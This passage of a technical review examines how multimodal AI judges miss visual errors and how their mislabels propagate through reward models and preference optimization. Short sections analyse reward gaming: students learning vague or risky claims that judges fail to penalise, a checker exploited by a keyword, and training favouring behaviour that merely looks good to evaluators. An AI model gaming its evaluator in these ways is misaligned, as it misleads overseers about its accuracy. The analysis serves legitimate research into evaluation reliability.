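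In single-answer scoring, most of the gain seems to come from how missed errors were counted. An error counted as missed only if every relevant score stayed the same, so each extra score added another chance for a random change. If three scores each have a 25% chance of changing at random, independently, at least one will change 58% of the time. The results for harmless edits support this explanation. Claude's scores stayed the same for 43.1% of them with the basic prompt and 26.3% with named criteria, a drop almost as large as the one for real errors. The gap between real errors and harmless edits did not grow by more than 0.2 points for any of the four judges.

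In pairwise comparison, named criteria reduced Claude's miss rate from 22.8% to 14.5%, but changed the other judges' miss rates by at most 1.5 percentage points. The researchers looked only at the criteria relevant to the planted error. A developer labelling new answers can't choose criteria that way because they don't know which error to expect.

A general description of what each score means, without separate criteria, raised the single-answer miss rate by 6.0 points for Claude and 4.3 for Gemini and left it almost unchanged for the other two judges.

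When prompts combined criteria with detailed grading rules, longer reasoning helped in single-answer scoring, but it generally increased the miss rate in pairwise comparison, where low or medium reasoning settings did better. The models' reasoning was hidden, so Khan and colleagues could not tell why.

### Errors that judges could find without the image

A judge can also describe a mistake in its justification without changing the score. To find such cases, Khan and colleagues gave the Gemini judge's justifications to a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether they identified any error. Counting these cases as detections improved the results only slightly, though more in single-answer scoring than in pairwise comparison. For most of the missed errors, the justification mentions no mistake. The check may overcount detections, because a complaint about something other than the planted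 error would also count.

A third format gives the judge the original answer as a reference. The judge can then find the error by comparing two texts, so misreading the image should hardly matter. Gemini still gave the altered answers a perfect score in 15.1% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 18.7%, Claude in 19.9% and Qwen in 21.8%. When the researchers paraphrased the reference, Gemini's figure rose to 18.8% and Qwen's to 23.1%. The judges may therefore have relied partly on matching words, which would make a reference less useful for answers phrased differently.

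A judge could reasonably give some of these answers a perfect score. In 174 of the 1,253 real errors, the altered answer only leaves out information or uses a vaguer term, such as "feline" for "orange tabby cat", and some of those answers may deserve full marks. But a blurry photograph doesn't explain a perfect score for a false statement, such as a count of eight boats when the reference has seven.

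### Perception failure and response anchoring in numbers

The test by Park and colleagues puts a number on each of the two failures. They took answers from MLLM-as-a-Judge and altered visual details, such as colours, counts and spatial relations, without disturbing the reasoning. They then used their direct question about the image to classify each judge's errors:

| Judge | Correct verdict | Perception failure | Response anchoring |
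|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B erred on 30.5% of the pairs, and it had answered the direct question correctly in slightly more than half of those cases. For Flex-Judge, a model of the same size trained to judge, that share was 60%.

The table doesn't show how much reading the image correctly helps a judge, because that depends on how often the judge reads it correctly. Suppose Qwen answered 80% of the direct questions correctly. It would then have misjudged about 21% of the pairs it read correctly (16.4 of every 80) and 70% of those it misread (14.0 of every 20). In that case, correct perception would matter a great deal, even though response anchoring caused more errors in total.

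Both judges are small by the standards of 2026, so the percentages may not hold for the leading models. In the FOCUS results, larger judges gave some wrong answers full marks even when they had a correct reference answer, which suggests that the second problem persists in larger models. Park and colleagues also trained a judge on altered answers of this kind, and it made fewer errors of both types.

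### Why bad reasoning makes an error easier to catch

Park and colleagues made a second set of altered answers with both a wrong visual detail and faulty reasoning. The judges preferred the correct answer to these more than 80% of the time. When only the visual detail was wrong, their accuracy was more than 10% lower.

Adding a second mistake makes an answer easier to reject because the judge can find that mistake in the text. Suppose a description of a harbour photograph reads, "There are eight boats, five to the left of the pier and two to the right." Five and two make seven, so a judge can reject the description without looking at the photograph. If it reads "five to the left and three to the right", the numbers add up, and the judge has to count the boats in the photograph.

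This matters for any benchmark that uses models' natural mistakes. A weak model that miscounts may also contradict itself or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow, and a judge can reject its answers for those reasons. As with informativeness bias, the judge then bases its verdict on the text, though here the verdict is correct. High accuracy on such answers is therefore weak evidence that the judge would catch a single wrong number in a fluent, consistent description, which is what a strong student is more likely to write.

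When a question has a short answer, a judge can also take a shortcut by checking only that answer and skipping the explanation. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) prevents this by planting a mistake, such as a misread spatial relation, in the reasoning while keeping the final answer correct. The judge then has to read the steps to see why the unaltered response is better.

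### Verdicts that do not follow a changed scene

Researchers can also change the image instead of the answer. If someone edits an eighth boat into the harbour photograph, a judge should stop accepting "seven boats". *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) compares how often judges can read a visual attribute with how often they register an edit to it. Across 18 combinations of judge and dataset, the typical judge registered the edit for only 54% of the attributes it could read. Judges could read an attribute but missed its edit for 13% (Qwen2.5-VL) to 46% (Llama-3.2-Vision) of all attributes.

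A judge may still be using an image even if its verdict stays the same after the image is edited. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision caught every error planted in the answers but scored zero on a measure of how its verdicts responded to edited images. A developer who relied on that measure alone would have rejected a judge that could find visual errors, so a low score on either test needs checking against the other.

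Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, used a simulator to control the scene exactly. Their benchmark, GridWM-Judge, shows an agent moving through a simple grid world to complete a task, such as opening doors in the right order. Each successful run has a counterpart in which a change to the world makes the same actions fail. A judge passes a pair only if it accepts the success and rejects the failure, so a judge that always gives the same verdict passes no pairs.

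On 432 pairs of runs, GPT-5.4 passed 32.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 8.8%, while flipping a coin for each run would pass 25%. A smaller test shows how a judge can score below chance: Claude rejected 91.7% of the failed runs but accepted only 25.0% of the successful ones. Testing it only on failed runs would have hidden how often it rejects successful ones.

In a further test with 98 pairs, GPT-5.4 passed 46.9% when given images and 76.5% when given the simulator's record of the scene instead. Misreading the images therefore explains much of its failure. The 23.5% it failed without images must have other causes. Following a run through a grid world also requires tracking events over time, so these pass rates are a poor guide to how well the same models would judge a description of one photograph.

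### Which kinds of error do judges miss most?

FOCUS contains spatial swaps, omissions and numerical errors, but Khan and colleagues report results only for four broad categories, averaged over judges and prompts. Spatial swaps, invented details and omissions belong to visual grounding, one of the two hardest categories in single-answer scoring. Numerical errors belong to visual reasoning, along with reordered steps, wrong causes and misread charts. Neither category has a separate rate for miscounts or left-right errors. With 90 spatial swaps, a separate rate for a single judge would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Park and colleagues also combine colours, counts and relations in their main results.

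*VIABLE*, which tests judges on answers meant to assist visually impaired people, provides some evidence on omissions. Of its 12 kinds of planted failure, leaving out important visible information was among those that judges persistently struggled to identify in all three of its collections. The category covers important details of any size, so it isn't a measure of missed small objects.

Figures for all three kinds of error exist for an older type of judge, the reward model. In *TLDR*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that labels every token of an answer as good or bad, whereas an ordinary one gives a single verdict on the whole answer. They built both types from the small model PaliGemma-3B and trained them on the same planted errors. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that could not see the images, made the errors by editing captions and answers to questions.

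The eight kinds of caption error include counts, small objects and spatial relations. A counting error might turn five cats into seven, and a spatial error might move a man from the left of a coffee table to the right. For small objects, the instructions were to alter only things the caption described as tiny or negligible. In one example, a tiny crystal Superman figure on a stack of books becomes a tiny plastic Batman figure in front of it. The category mixes changes of identity, material and position, and it depends on the caption's wording rather than the number of pixels the object covers.

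Fu and colleagues tested whether each model could tell correct captions from altered ones. They also trained a version of TLDR without adjusting the connector. Accuracy by kind was:

| Kind of error | Ordinary reward model | TLDR | TLDR, connector unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 71.0% | 73.9% | 68.1% |
| Small objects | 79.0% | 75.0% | 71.8% |
| Spatial relations | 74.1% | 60.2% | 51.8% |
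| Visual attributes, such as colour | 89.8% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Object identity | 73.2% | 90.6% | 86.9% |
| All eight kinds | 81.1% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

TLDR was better overall but worse on small objects and much worse on spatial relations. Fu and colleagues suspect these weaker results arise because one token labeled as bad is enough to reject the whole answer, so a single false alarm can reject a correct caption. But such false alarms should lower accuracy for every kind of error, and TLDR did very well on object identity.

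The share of spatial errors that TLDR missed can be estimated from its accuracy, assuming that each kind of error had equal numbers of correct and altered captions and that false alarms were equally common for all kinds. Accuracy is then the average of the share of correct captions accepted and the share of altered captions rejected. To reach 90.6% on object identity, TLDR must have accepted at least 81.2% of the correct captions. It could then have rejected at most 39.2% of the captions with a wrong spatial relation, 66.6% of those with a wrong count and 68.8% of those with an altered small object. If correct captions about positions caused more false alarms than others, the true detection rate for spatial errors could be higher.

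Training the connector helped most where TLDR was weakest. It added 8.4 points for spatial relations and 5.8 for counts, but nothing for visual attributes. The encoder stayed the same, so its output must already have contained some of the missing information about positions and numbers. This agrees with the counting experiments in which a readout recovered numbers that the model got wrong.

These results come from a model with 3 billion parameters that received images at 448 by 448 pixels, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The ranking of error types by difficulty may also have changed. It already depended on the judge's design, since TLDR did worst on spatial relations, while the ordinary reward model, trained on the same data, did worst on counting. Fu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to mark the bad tokens, and its verdicts on whole answers were right only 52.9% of the time, though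 unlike TLDR it had not been trained on the planted errors.

Marking individual tokens helped GPT-4V correct its captions. TLDR flagged 25 of 800 captions written by GPT-4V, which then tried to correct them. When GPT-4V was given the words TLDR had marked, it changed 21 captions, and people rated 12 of them better and 2 worse. When it was told only that a caption contained an error, it changed 15, and people rated 2 better and 2 worse. In one marked caption, GPT-4V corrected a stack of six books to five.

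## Calculating what missed errors do in training

A judge that misses most errors can still train a student to avoid them, depending on which answer the judge picks when it detects no error. If it guesses at random, its right and wrong guesses cancel out on average, and the few errors it catches push the student towards the correct answer. If it tends to pick the wrong answer, the same detection rate can train the student to make the error.

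### From missed errors to wrong labels

Take many pairs of descriptions in which one is correct and the other differs only by one error. The judge catches the error with probability d and then picks the correct description. If it misses the error, it picks the wrong description with probability b. The label is therefore wrong with probability

e = (1 − d) × b

Suppose the judge catches 30% of errors, so d = 0.3. In one set of pairs, the descriptions differ only in whether they say there are seven boats or eight. A judge that misses the miscount is equally likely to favour either description, so b = 0.5 and e = 0.35. In another set, both descriptions give the right number of boats, but one adds a lighthouse that isn't in the photograph. A judge that misses this error may well favour the description with the extra detail. If b = 0.8, then e = 0.56, and most labels favour the description with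 the invented lighthouse.

Let d be the share of errors the judge catches, and b the share of missed errors where it prefers the wrong answer. Most labels are wrong whenever d is below 1 − 1/(2b). For b = 0.8, the judge has to catch at least 37.5% of the errors to avoid this. If it always prefers the wrong answer when it misses the error (b = 1), it has to catch at least half.

Ties lower the share of wrong labels, because a tied pair produces no label. If the judge called a tie in half the cases where it missed the error, that share would fall to 27% for the boats and 43% for the lighthouse.

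### The reward margin

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a numerical reward and makes the probability of preferring one answer depend on the difference between the two rewards. Let m be the correct answer's reward minus the wrong answer's. The probability that a label favours the correct answer is then

σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

Training looks for the margin that makes the observed labels most probable, which means minimising

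L(m) = −(1 − e) ln σ(m) − e ln σ(−m)

The slope of this loss is σ(m) − (1 − e). It is zero when σ(m) = 1 − e, which gives

m = ln((1 − e) / e)

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the general form of this result and shows that the minimum is unique when e lies strictly between 0 and 1. For the boats, the margin is ln(0.65/0.35) = +0.62, so the reward model scores the correct count higher. For the lighthouse, the margin is ln(0.44/0.56) = −0.24, so it scores the invented detail higher.

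### What direct preference optimization does with the margin

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the method from a student that seeks high reward but pays a penalty for moving away from its starting model. A setting called β controls the size of the penalty. The best such student multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rescaling is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels when one compares them:

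change in ln(probability of correct answer / probability of wrong answer) = (1/β) × ln((1 − e) / e)

At β = 0.1, the lighthouse margin of −0.24 becomes −2.41, and the odds of the wrong description rise about elevenfold relative to the starting model. A student that originally wrote the correct description nine times as often as the wrong one would write the wrong one slightly more often after training. For the boats, the odds of the correct description rise about 490-fold.

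The formula describes the result of training all the way to the optimum. At β = 0.01, a value researchers use, the odds of the lighthouse would rise about 30 billion-fold, and no ordinary training run gets that far. The formula also fixes only the ratio between the two answers. Wills and colleagues point out that both can lose probability while the ratio moves as predicted, for example if the student starts writing "several boats" instead.

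### When more data helps and when it hurts

With a limited number of labels, the sign of the fitted margin depends on which answer happens to get the majority. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that the majority favours the wrong answer is:

| Labels on similar pairs | Boats (e = 0.35) | Lighthouse (e = 0.56) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 15% | 66% |
| 101 | 0.1% | 89% |
| 1,001 | almost 0% | over 99.9% |

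More labels make the student more certain of whichever answer the judge tends to prefer, which is correct for the boats but wrong for the lighthouse. A student trained on a small dataset might still learn the correct answer about the lighthouse by chance, but a large dataset removes that possibility.

Theory on mislabelled preference data supports the favourable case. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that a student can rank new pairs almost perfectly even when just under 50% of labels are randomly wrong, if data are plentiful and the two kinds of example are easy to tell apart. When they are harder to tell apart, the number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the label error rate. This factor is 11 at e = 0.35 and 100 at e = 0.45. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust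 DPO*, derive an error bound with the same dependence on e for a version of preference optimization that corrects for label errors, which requires the developer to know the error rate.

Two experiments suggest that models can still learn from labels with random errors, but less well. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels were wrong, close to the share for the boats, and the trend found with clean labels still held, with a slightly looser fit. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a small language model on about 20,000 text comparisons and flipped some of the labels at random. Its win rate against a model trained on the original labels was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped. Labels that are right on average therefore don't guarantee a good student model when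 the dataset is of ordinary size.

A shared bias doesn't average out, and even a small one can have a large effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of a bias among human raters that moves a preference probability from 0.50 to 0.53. At β = 0.1, that shift would multiply the odds of the favoured answer by 3.3.

### Errors that both answers share

Suppose both descriptions say there are eight boats, and one of them adds the soft morning light. Whichever the judge prefers, the label carries no information about the count. If the miscount lowers each reward by k, the margin is unchanged:

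(r₁ − k) − (r₂ − k) = r₁ − r₂

Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a question changes neither the preference probabilities nor the best student. In direct preference optimization, if both answers open with the same words, such as "There are eight boats", the probability of those words cancels exactly when the answers are compared. If different words come before the count, the count cancels only approximately. Training on the rest of the answer may still change how often the student writes "eight", but only as a side effect.

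When reinforcement learning compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, a penalty that applies equally to every answer also has no effect, because it lowers the average by the same amount.

Even a perfect judge can only choose among the answers it receives. If a student counts the boats correctly in one answer out of ten, both answers in a pair will be wrong 81% of the time, and all the answers in a group of eight will be wrong 43% of the time. When the wrong counts differ, the judge can still favour the closer one, such as eight over nine when there are seven boats, but it can't teach the student to write seven.

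### When a risky detail pays

In reinforcement learning on scores, the student can also avoid a claim altogether. It might write "several boats" instead of "eight boats", or leave out the buoy. Let a specific claim earn g extra points for detail, let it be wrong with probability q, and let the judge deduct c points when it catches the error. On average, making the claim changes the score by

g − q × d × c

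so it pays when g exceeds qdc. With g = 0.2, q = 0.5 and c = 1, a claim that is as likely to be wrong as right pays whenever the judge catches fewer than 40% of errors. At d = 0.3, the student gains 0.05 points on average by making it.

The detection rate d also determines how often a claim can be wrong and still raise the expected reward. With the same g and c, the limit is 20% of the time under a perfect judge and 67% at d = 0.3. Below d = 0.2, even a claim that is always wrong raises the expected reward.

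*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about exams that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such exams, guessing maximises a model's expected score however unsure it is. The examiner in this argument catches every error, so the incentive to guess comes entirely from the scoring. A judge that misses errors further weakens the deterrent to guessing, even if its instructions include a penalty for wrong answers. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) contains a related proof that when human evaluators see only part of what happened, training favours behaviour that looks good to them. A judge that receives a photograph too coarse to show the buoy is in a similar position.

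Judges also penalise some true claims. If a judge penalises a true claim with probability f, the average deduction becomes c × (qd + (1 − q)f). In the example, a false-alarm rate of 10% would lower the threshold for d from 0.4 to 0.3, but only because the judge now discourages true claims as well. On average, a false claim loses c × (d − f) more than a true one.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model reinforcement learning that scores answers as simply right or wrong. In their model, wrong answers die out if d − f is positive and take over if it is negative. As long as d − f is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change the final outcome. They found the same boundary when they used artificially corrupted scores to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. In the single-answer tests by Khan and colleagues, the comparable difference was at most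 about 11 points.

Rad and colleagues' model doesn't include vague answers or a bonus for detail, so its reassuring result doesn't rule out a student learning to make risky claims. With d = 0.3 and no false alarms, a student would learn to prefer "seven" to "eight", but it would also learn to state a number when it is very uncertain how many boats there are.

### Where the assumptions fail

These formulas assume enough data, a student flexible enough to fit the margins, pairs similar enough to share d and b, and error rates that stay fixed during training.

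Labelling errors average out only when there are many labels on pairs that the student treats alike. Real datasets often label each pair once, so a student that memorises individual pairs has only one label to fit for each. The margin that best fits that label is infinite, and it favours the wrong response if the label is wrong. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a synthetic experiment in which direct preference optimization was prone to this kind of overfitting.

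A student that can't read the count from the image can't learn to prefer the correct count, however good the labels are. It may learn a cue in the text instead. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, found this in reward models built on InternVL2-8B. One of their datasets, POVID, creates rejected answers by adding invented details to correct ones. A reward model trained and tested on POVID without any images picked the right answer 99.5% of the time. With images, the score was 100%, but a model trained on POVID could fall to 47.8% accuracy on a different dataset, slightly worse than guessing. Pairs that differ in one visual error can therefore teach a student how planted errors tend to be worded.

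A more flexible reward model doesn't help if the judge's preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the judge compares three descriptions: seven boats, eight boats, and eight boats with an invented lighthouse. If the first beats the second by 0.62 in log-odds and the third beats the second by 0.24, the first must beat the third by 0.38, or 59% of the time. A judge distracted by the lighthouse might choose the third more than the remaining 41% of the time. No set of rewards can then reproduce all three results, and Wills and colleagues prove that a larger model can't remove the mismatch.

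Mixing different kinds of pair causes a more serious problem, because the judge's average error rate is then a poor guide to what a student will learn about each kind. With equal numbers of boat and lighthouse pairs, 45.5% of the labels would be wrong. Although that is below the 50% limit, a flexible student would still learn to invent lighthouses, because it can tell the two kinds apart and fit each separately. Luo and colleagues confirm that a minority of wrong labels can mislead a student if the errors depend on some feature of the answers. In their simulations, with error rates of 10% to 40%, ordinary direct preference optimization ended up an average of 0.38 radians from the true direction of preference when errors were random, and 0.59 radians when they were tied to an irrelevant feature. With clean labels, the gap was about 0.15 radians.

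Error rates can also change as the student learns which mistakes the judge doesn't penalize. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty automatic scoring, mostly in mathematics and programming, and concludes that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. It describes an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". Training with that checker reduced accuracy on arithmetic tasks to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. In another case, the share of wrong answers that a checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them grew stronger. In the example with g = 0.2 and c = 1, the judge would discourage any claim more than 29% likely to be wrong before such a drop, but would reward even claims that are always wrong after it.

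## Measurements on models trained with AI feedback

To show that a judge's missed errors harm a student, researchers would have to train several copies of one model on the same preference pairs and change only the labels. One copy would get its labels from a weak judge and another from a strong one. A third would get correct labels, but with a known share of the miscount labels reversed. The researchers would test each copy on counts, small objects and positions separately, and repeat the training a few times to see how much the scores vary by chance. No such experiment seems to have been published. Existing studies either change the labels in some other kind of training or compare students that differ in much more than their labels.

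Separate tests for each type of error matter because bad labels can affect a student model in several ways. The model may miscount boats more often than before. It may miscount them as often as before but invent fewer lighthouses, which raises its overall score. Or it may write "several boats", which avoids the miscount without getting better at counting.

### Experiments that change the labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a text-only experiment in which researchers randomly swapped up to 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons of chatbot replies, and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the average reward margin of a model with 86 million parameters. Halving it for a model with 2 billion parameters required swapping 32.6%. Random swaps imitate a judge that guesses when it misses an error, but not one that tends to prefer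 the more detailed answer.

In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) came closer to comparing judges of images by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini whether the preferred answer in each of 8,386 published preference pairs was more faithful to the image. A pair passed if either judge approved. The judges rejected 568 pairs with plain instructions, and adding two worked examples to the prompt more than doubled that number to 1,254. LLaVA-1.5-7B rewrote the preferred answers in rejected pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini selected which rewrites to keep.

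Before training, 53.0% of the model's captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. This fell to 37.7% for a student trained on the original pairs, 36.0% with plain judging and 40.3% with the worked examples. The test has 300 images, so the first two students differ by about five captions. The judged students also had a different training objective, and Alqahtani and colleagues did not repeat the runs. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the judges, and it includes no scores for counts or positions.

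The best evidence broken down by question type comes from supervised training, in which the student learns from correct answers instead of preference pairs. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) generated pairs of yes-or-no questions from existing annotations of photographs, such as whether an image contains exactly one toilet and whether it contains exactly six. In an audit of 100 pairs that Qwen3-VL-8B seemed to get wrong, 45 were clear errors by the model, 37 had a wrong label and 18 were ambiguous.

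Three judges (Claude Sonnet 5, Seed2.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash) then answered the questions from the images without seeing the stored labels. Qi and Wang kept a pair only if most of the judges agreed with both labels. They trained some students on 12,000 checked pairs and others on 12,000 unchecked ones, with the same settings, and tested them on 747 new pairs that a person had labelled. A pair counted as correct only if both answers were right:

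| Type of question | Before training | Checked labels | Unchecked labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 98.0% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Left/right and above/below | 66.7% | 96.8% | 96.2% |
| Colour | 88.0% | 90.3% | 81.6% |
| Presence of an object | 95.9% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Negation ("is there no toaster?") | 88.7% | 79.7% | 37.8% |

Bad labels did not appear to harm counting or spatial relations, but the counting result is weak evidence. A simple classifier that saw only the question text got 94.0% of the counting pairs right, because the question generator used the singular only when asking about one object. A student model could learn that cue from either the checked or the unchecked pairs without learning to count.

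The spatial result is more informative, since the text classifier got only 68.0% of those pairs right. Most of the gain came from above and below, where the model started at 42.9%. It already scored 91.8% on left and right, much higher than the older models in the spatial experiments. However, the test excluded questions the human labeller couldn't answer from the image, which removed many hard cases.

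A further test casts doubt on how well the spatial skill carried over. Qi and Wang showed the models 103 photographs of one object under another and asked whether the first object was under the second and whether it was on the second. The original model answered both questions correctly for 84.5% of the photographs, compared with 26.4% for the students trained on checked labels and 2.3% for those trained on unchecked labels. Yet the same students almost always picked the right caption from a choice of four. Training had made them worse at answering yes-or-no questions about the arrangement, but they could still recognize it.

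The negation result shows that the amount of label noise can be a poor predictor of harm. The judges approved 39.5% of the negation pairs, a higher share than for any other type, yet unchecked negation labels did by far the most damage. The students had learned to answer these questions from their wording, and they were right on 4.0% of negations about absent objects.

### Students that name fewer objects

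There is much more evidence on whether preference training stops student models from inventing objects. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) compared four public student models with LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model they all started from. Only one, RLAIF-V, learned from the judgments of another open model. According to *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025), RLAIF-V's developers split each answer into single claims, had LLaVA-NeXT-34B check each claim with a yes-or-no question, and used the results to build preference pairs.

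The other student models had different sources of feedback. CHAIR-DPO learned from a reward based on CHAIR, the measure of invented objects that Lee also used for testing. CSR scored its own answers and corrected the scores with a model that matches images and text. HA-DPO learned from rejected answers with inserted errors.

Lee had each model describe 500 photographs in detail and compared the objects it named with human annotations. The hallucination rate counts every mention, so an invented boat named three times in a caption counts three times.

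| Model | Hallucination rate | Object recall | Object categories per caption | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.39% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 89.7 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.39% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93.4 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.90% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 77.6 |
| CSR | 5.49% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75.1 |
| HA-DPO | 12.07% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 83.5 |

RLAIF-V removed about three quarters of the hallucinated mentions, but it also stopped naming many objects that were there. Lee combined the two effects in an F1 score, which rose by 1.8 points on these photographs and 0.5 on a second set of 500. Neither gain was statistically significant.

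A model can lower its hallucination rate just by generating less text, so Lee measured how much of the improvement the original model could achieve that way. Lee added a constant to the score of the token that ends a text, which made LLaVA-1.5 stop sooner. Larger constants produced shorter captions that named fewer objects.

Lee then chose the constant at which LLaVA-1.5 had the same object recall as RLAIF-V, using half the photographs to set it and the other half to measure the result. With that constant, the hallucination rate was about 7.65%, so early stopping reproduced this share of RLAIF-V's gain:

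(14.39 − 7.65) / (14.39 − 3.39) = 61%

The margin of error runs from 48% to 74%, and the second set of photographs gave 58%. On the first set, early stopping reproduced 77% of the gain for CHAIR-DPO and 86% for CSR. For RLAIF-V, it reproduced only 20% on images from *AMBER* (2023), a hallucination benchmark, where RLAIF-V's recall had fallen by only 1.8 points.

Early stopping works as a comparison because captions tend to start with the obvious objects and become less reliable as they go on. RLAIF-V's captions are slightly longer than the original model's, so early stopping doesn't describe what it does. At equal recall, LLaVA-1.5 wrote about 52 words and RLAIF-V 93. Because RLAIF-V writes more text about fewer things, matching the captions by length would have hidden the effect.

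The remaining 4.3 points of improvement probably reflect better use of the image. Lee took captions by LLaVA-1.5 and measured how likely each student was to write the same object words in the same places. On average, training made RLAIF-V about 1,000 times less likely than LLaVA-1.5 to name an object that wasn't in the photograph, but also about 15 times less likely to name one that was. When Lee swapped in a different photograph, most of the difference between real and invented objects disappeared, so RLAIF-V must have been using the image to tell them apart.

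To test whether RLAIF-V lost objects only because it stopped too soon, Lee lengthened the captions by lowering the score of the end token. RLAIF-V recovered only 2% of its lost recall, CHAIR-DPO 9% and CSR 4%. Nearly all the added mentions repeated objects that the caption had already named. For example, after describing a wedding couple with a cake, RLAIF-V added that they were enjoying their cake together.

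The captions from the original model, LLaVA-1.5, named 47% of the objects that RLAIF-V missed. Lee therefore added objects to RLAIF-V's captions when LLaVA-1.5 had named them with confidence. On the second set of photographs, this raised RLAIF-V's recall to 79.2%, close to LLaVA-1.5's 80.1%. Fewer than half of the added objects were in the photographs, but the combined captions still had a lower share of invented objects than LLaVA-1.5's.

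The loss of recall could occur even if the judge read every image correctly. CHAIR-DPO, whose reward came from the hallucination measure itself, lost even more recall than RLAIF-V. If training rewards a model for avoiding false claims and doesn't penalize omissions, leaving out an object it is unsure about is a safe choice, and better detection of false claims would not change that.

The test also doesn't measure most of what matters in the harbour example. A caption gets full credit for "boats" whether it says there are seven or eight, and whichever side of the pier it puts them on. Lee doesn't separate objects by size either, so small objects could account for most of the lost recall or almost none of it.

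### Asking for more complete answers

Changing the labels can make a student name more objects. Han and colleagues built preference pairs without using another model as the judge. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B write three answers for each image, extracted the claims, and asked the same model a short question about each claim, such as "Is there a knife in the image?" In each pair, they preferred the answer with fewer claims to which the model answered no. This method uses the opposite of response anchoring, since a model may mention a nonexistent knife in a long description but correctly answer no when asked about it directly.

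Counting denied claims gives an advantage to answers with few claims. In one version, Han and colleagues therefore accepted a preferred answer only if it made at least as many claims as the rejected one. On AMBER, where coverage means the share of annotated objects that a caption mentions, the two versions compared as follows:

| Training | Coverage | Captions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
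| None | 51.0% | 36.4% |
| Fewest denied claims | 50.2% | 10.3% |
| Fewest denied claims, at least as many claims | 57.8% | 25.9% |

Han and colleagues present this as a trade-off and chose the version with fewer hallucinations. But the student with the extra rule scored better than the original model on both measures, so training can reduce hallucinations while making captions more complete. The rule also discarded 53% of the preference pairs, so some of the difference between the two students may come from the smaller training set.

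### Relations that got worse

Besides captions, AMBER has yes-or-no questions about objects, attributes and relations. Han and colleagues report these accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B and students based on it. Their own student is listed as "self-consistency", and LLaVA-RLHF was trained on human preferences.

| Model | Absent objects | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.5% | 72.0% | 73.9% |
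| RLAIF-V | 90.4% | 68.4% | 51.4% |
| Self-consistency | 91.7% | 76.5% | 64.5% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 62.6% | 66.3% | 51.5% |

RLAIF-V became much better at denying absent objects and much worse at relations. The correct answer to every question in the first column is "no", so a student that answers "no" more often will score higher there whether or not its perception has improved. On POPE, which tests whether objects are present, Lee found that RLAIF-V does answer "no" more often. Its share of "yes" answers on randomly chosen objects fell from 40.6% to 33.5%, and its accuracy fell from 88.4% to 82.8%. When Lee shifted the original model towards "no" by the same amount, its accuracy fell almost exactly as much.

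That shift does not fully explain the result for relations. Han and colleagues report precision and recall, from which each model's pattern of answers can be calculated. Both models correctly denied 60% of the false relations, but LLaVA-1.5 wrongly denied about 16% of the true ones, while RLAIF-V wrongly denied about 55%. A simple preference for "no" would also have raised the share of false relations that RLAIF-V denied. RLAIF-V had almost stopped distinguishing true relations from false ones. It would have scored higher by answering "yes" to every question, since "no" is the correct answer to only about 41% of them.

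For the self-consistency student, the two figures were 87% and 51%, which looks more like a general shift towards "no". Its F1 score on relations rose slightly in the results table, from 65.6 to 67.0, even though its accuracy fell by 9.4 points, because that score gives credit only for correct "no" answers. The paper's text gives a slightly lower F1 of 64.2.

This is the clearest case of an error becoming more common after training on AI feedback, but the judge may not be the cause. LLaVA-RLHF, which was trained on human labels, did just as badly on relations. AMBER's relation questions also cover physical contact between objects, so the figures can't show whether a student model would make a spatial error such as putting the buoy on the wrong side of the pier.

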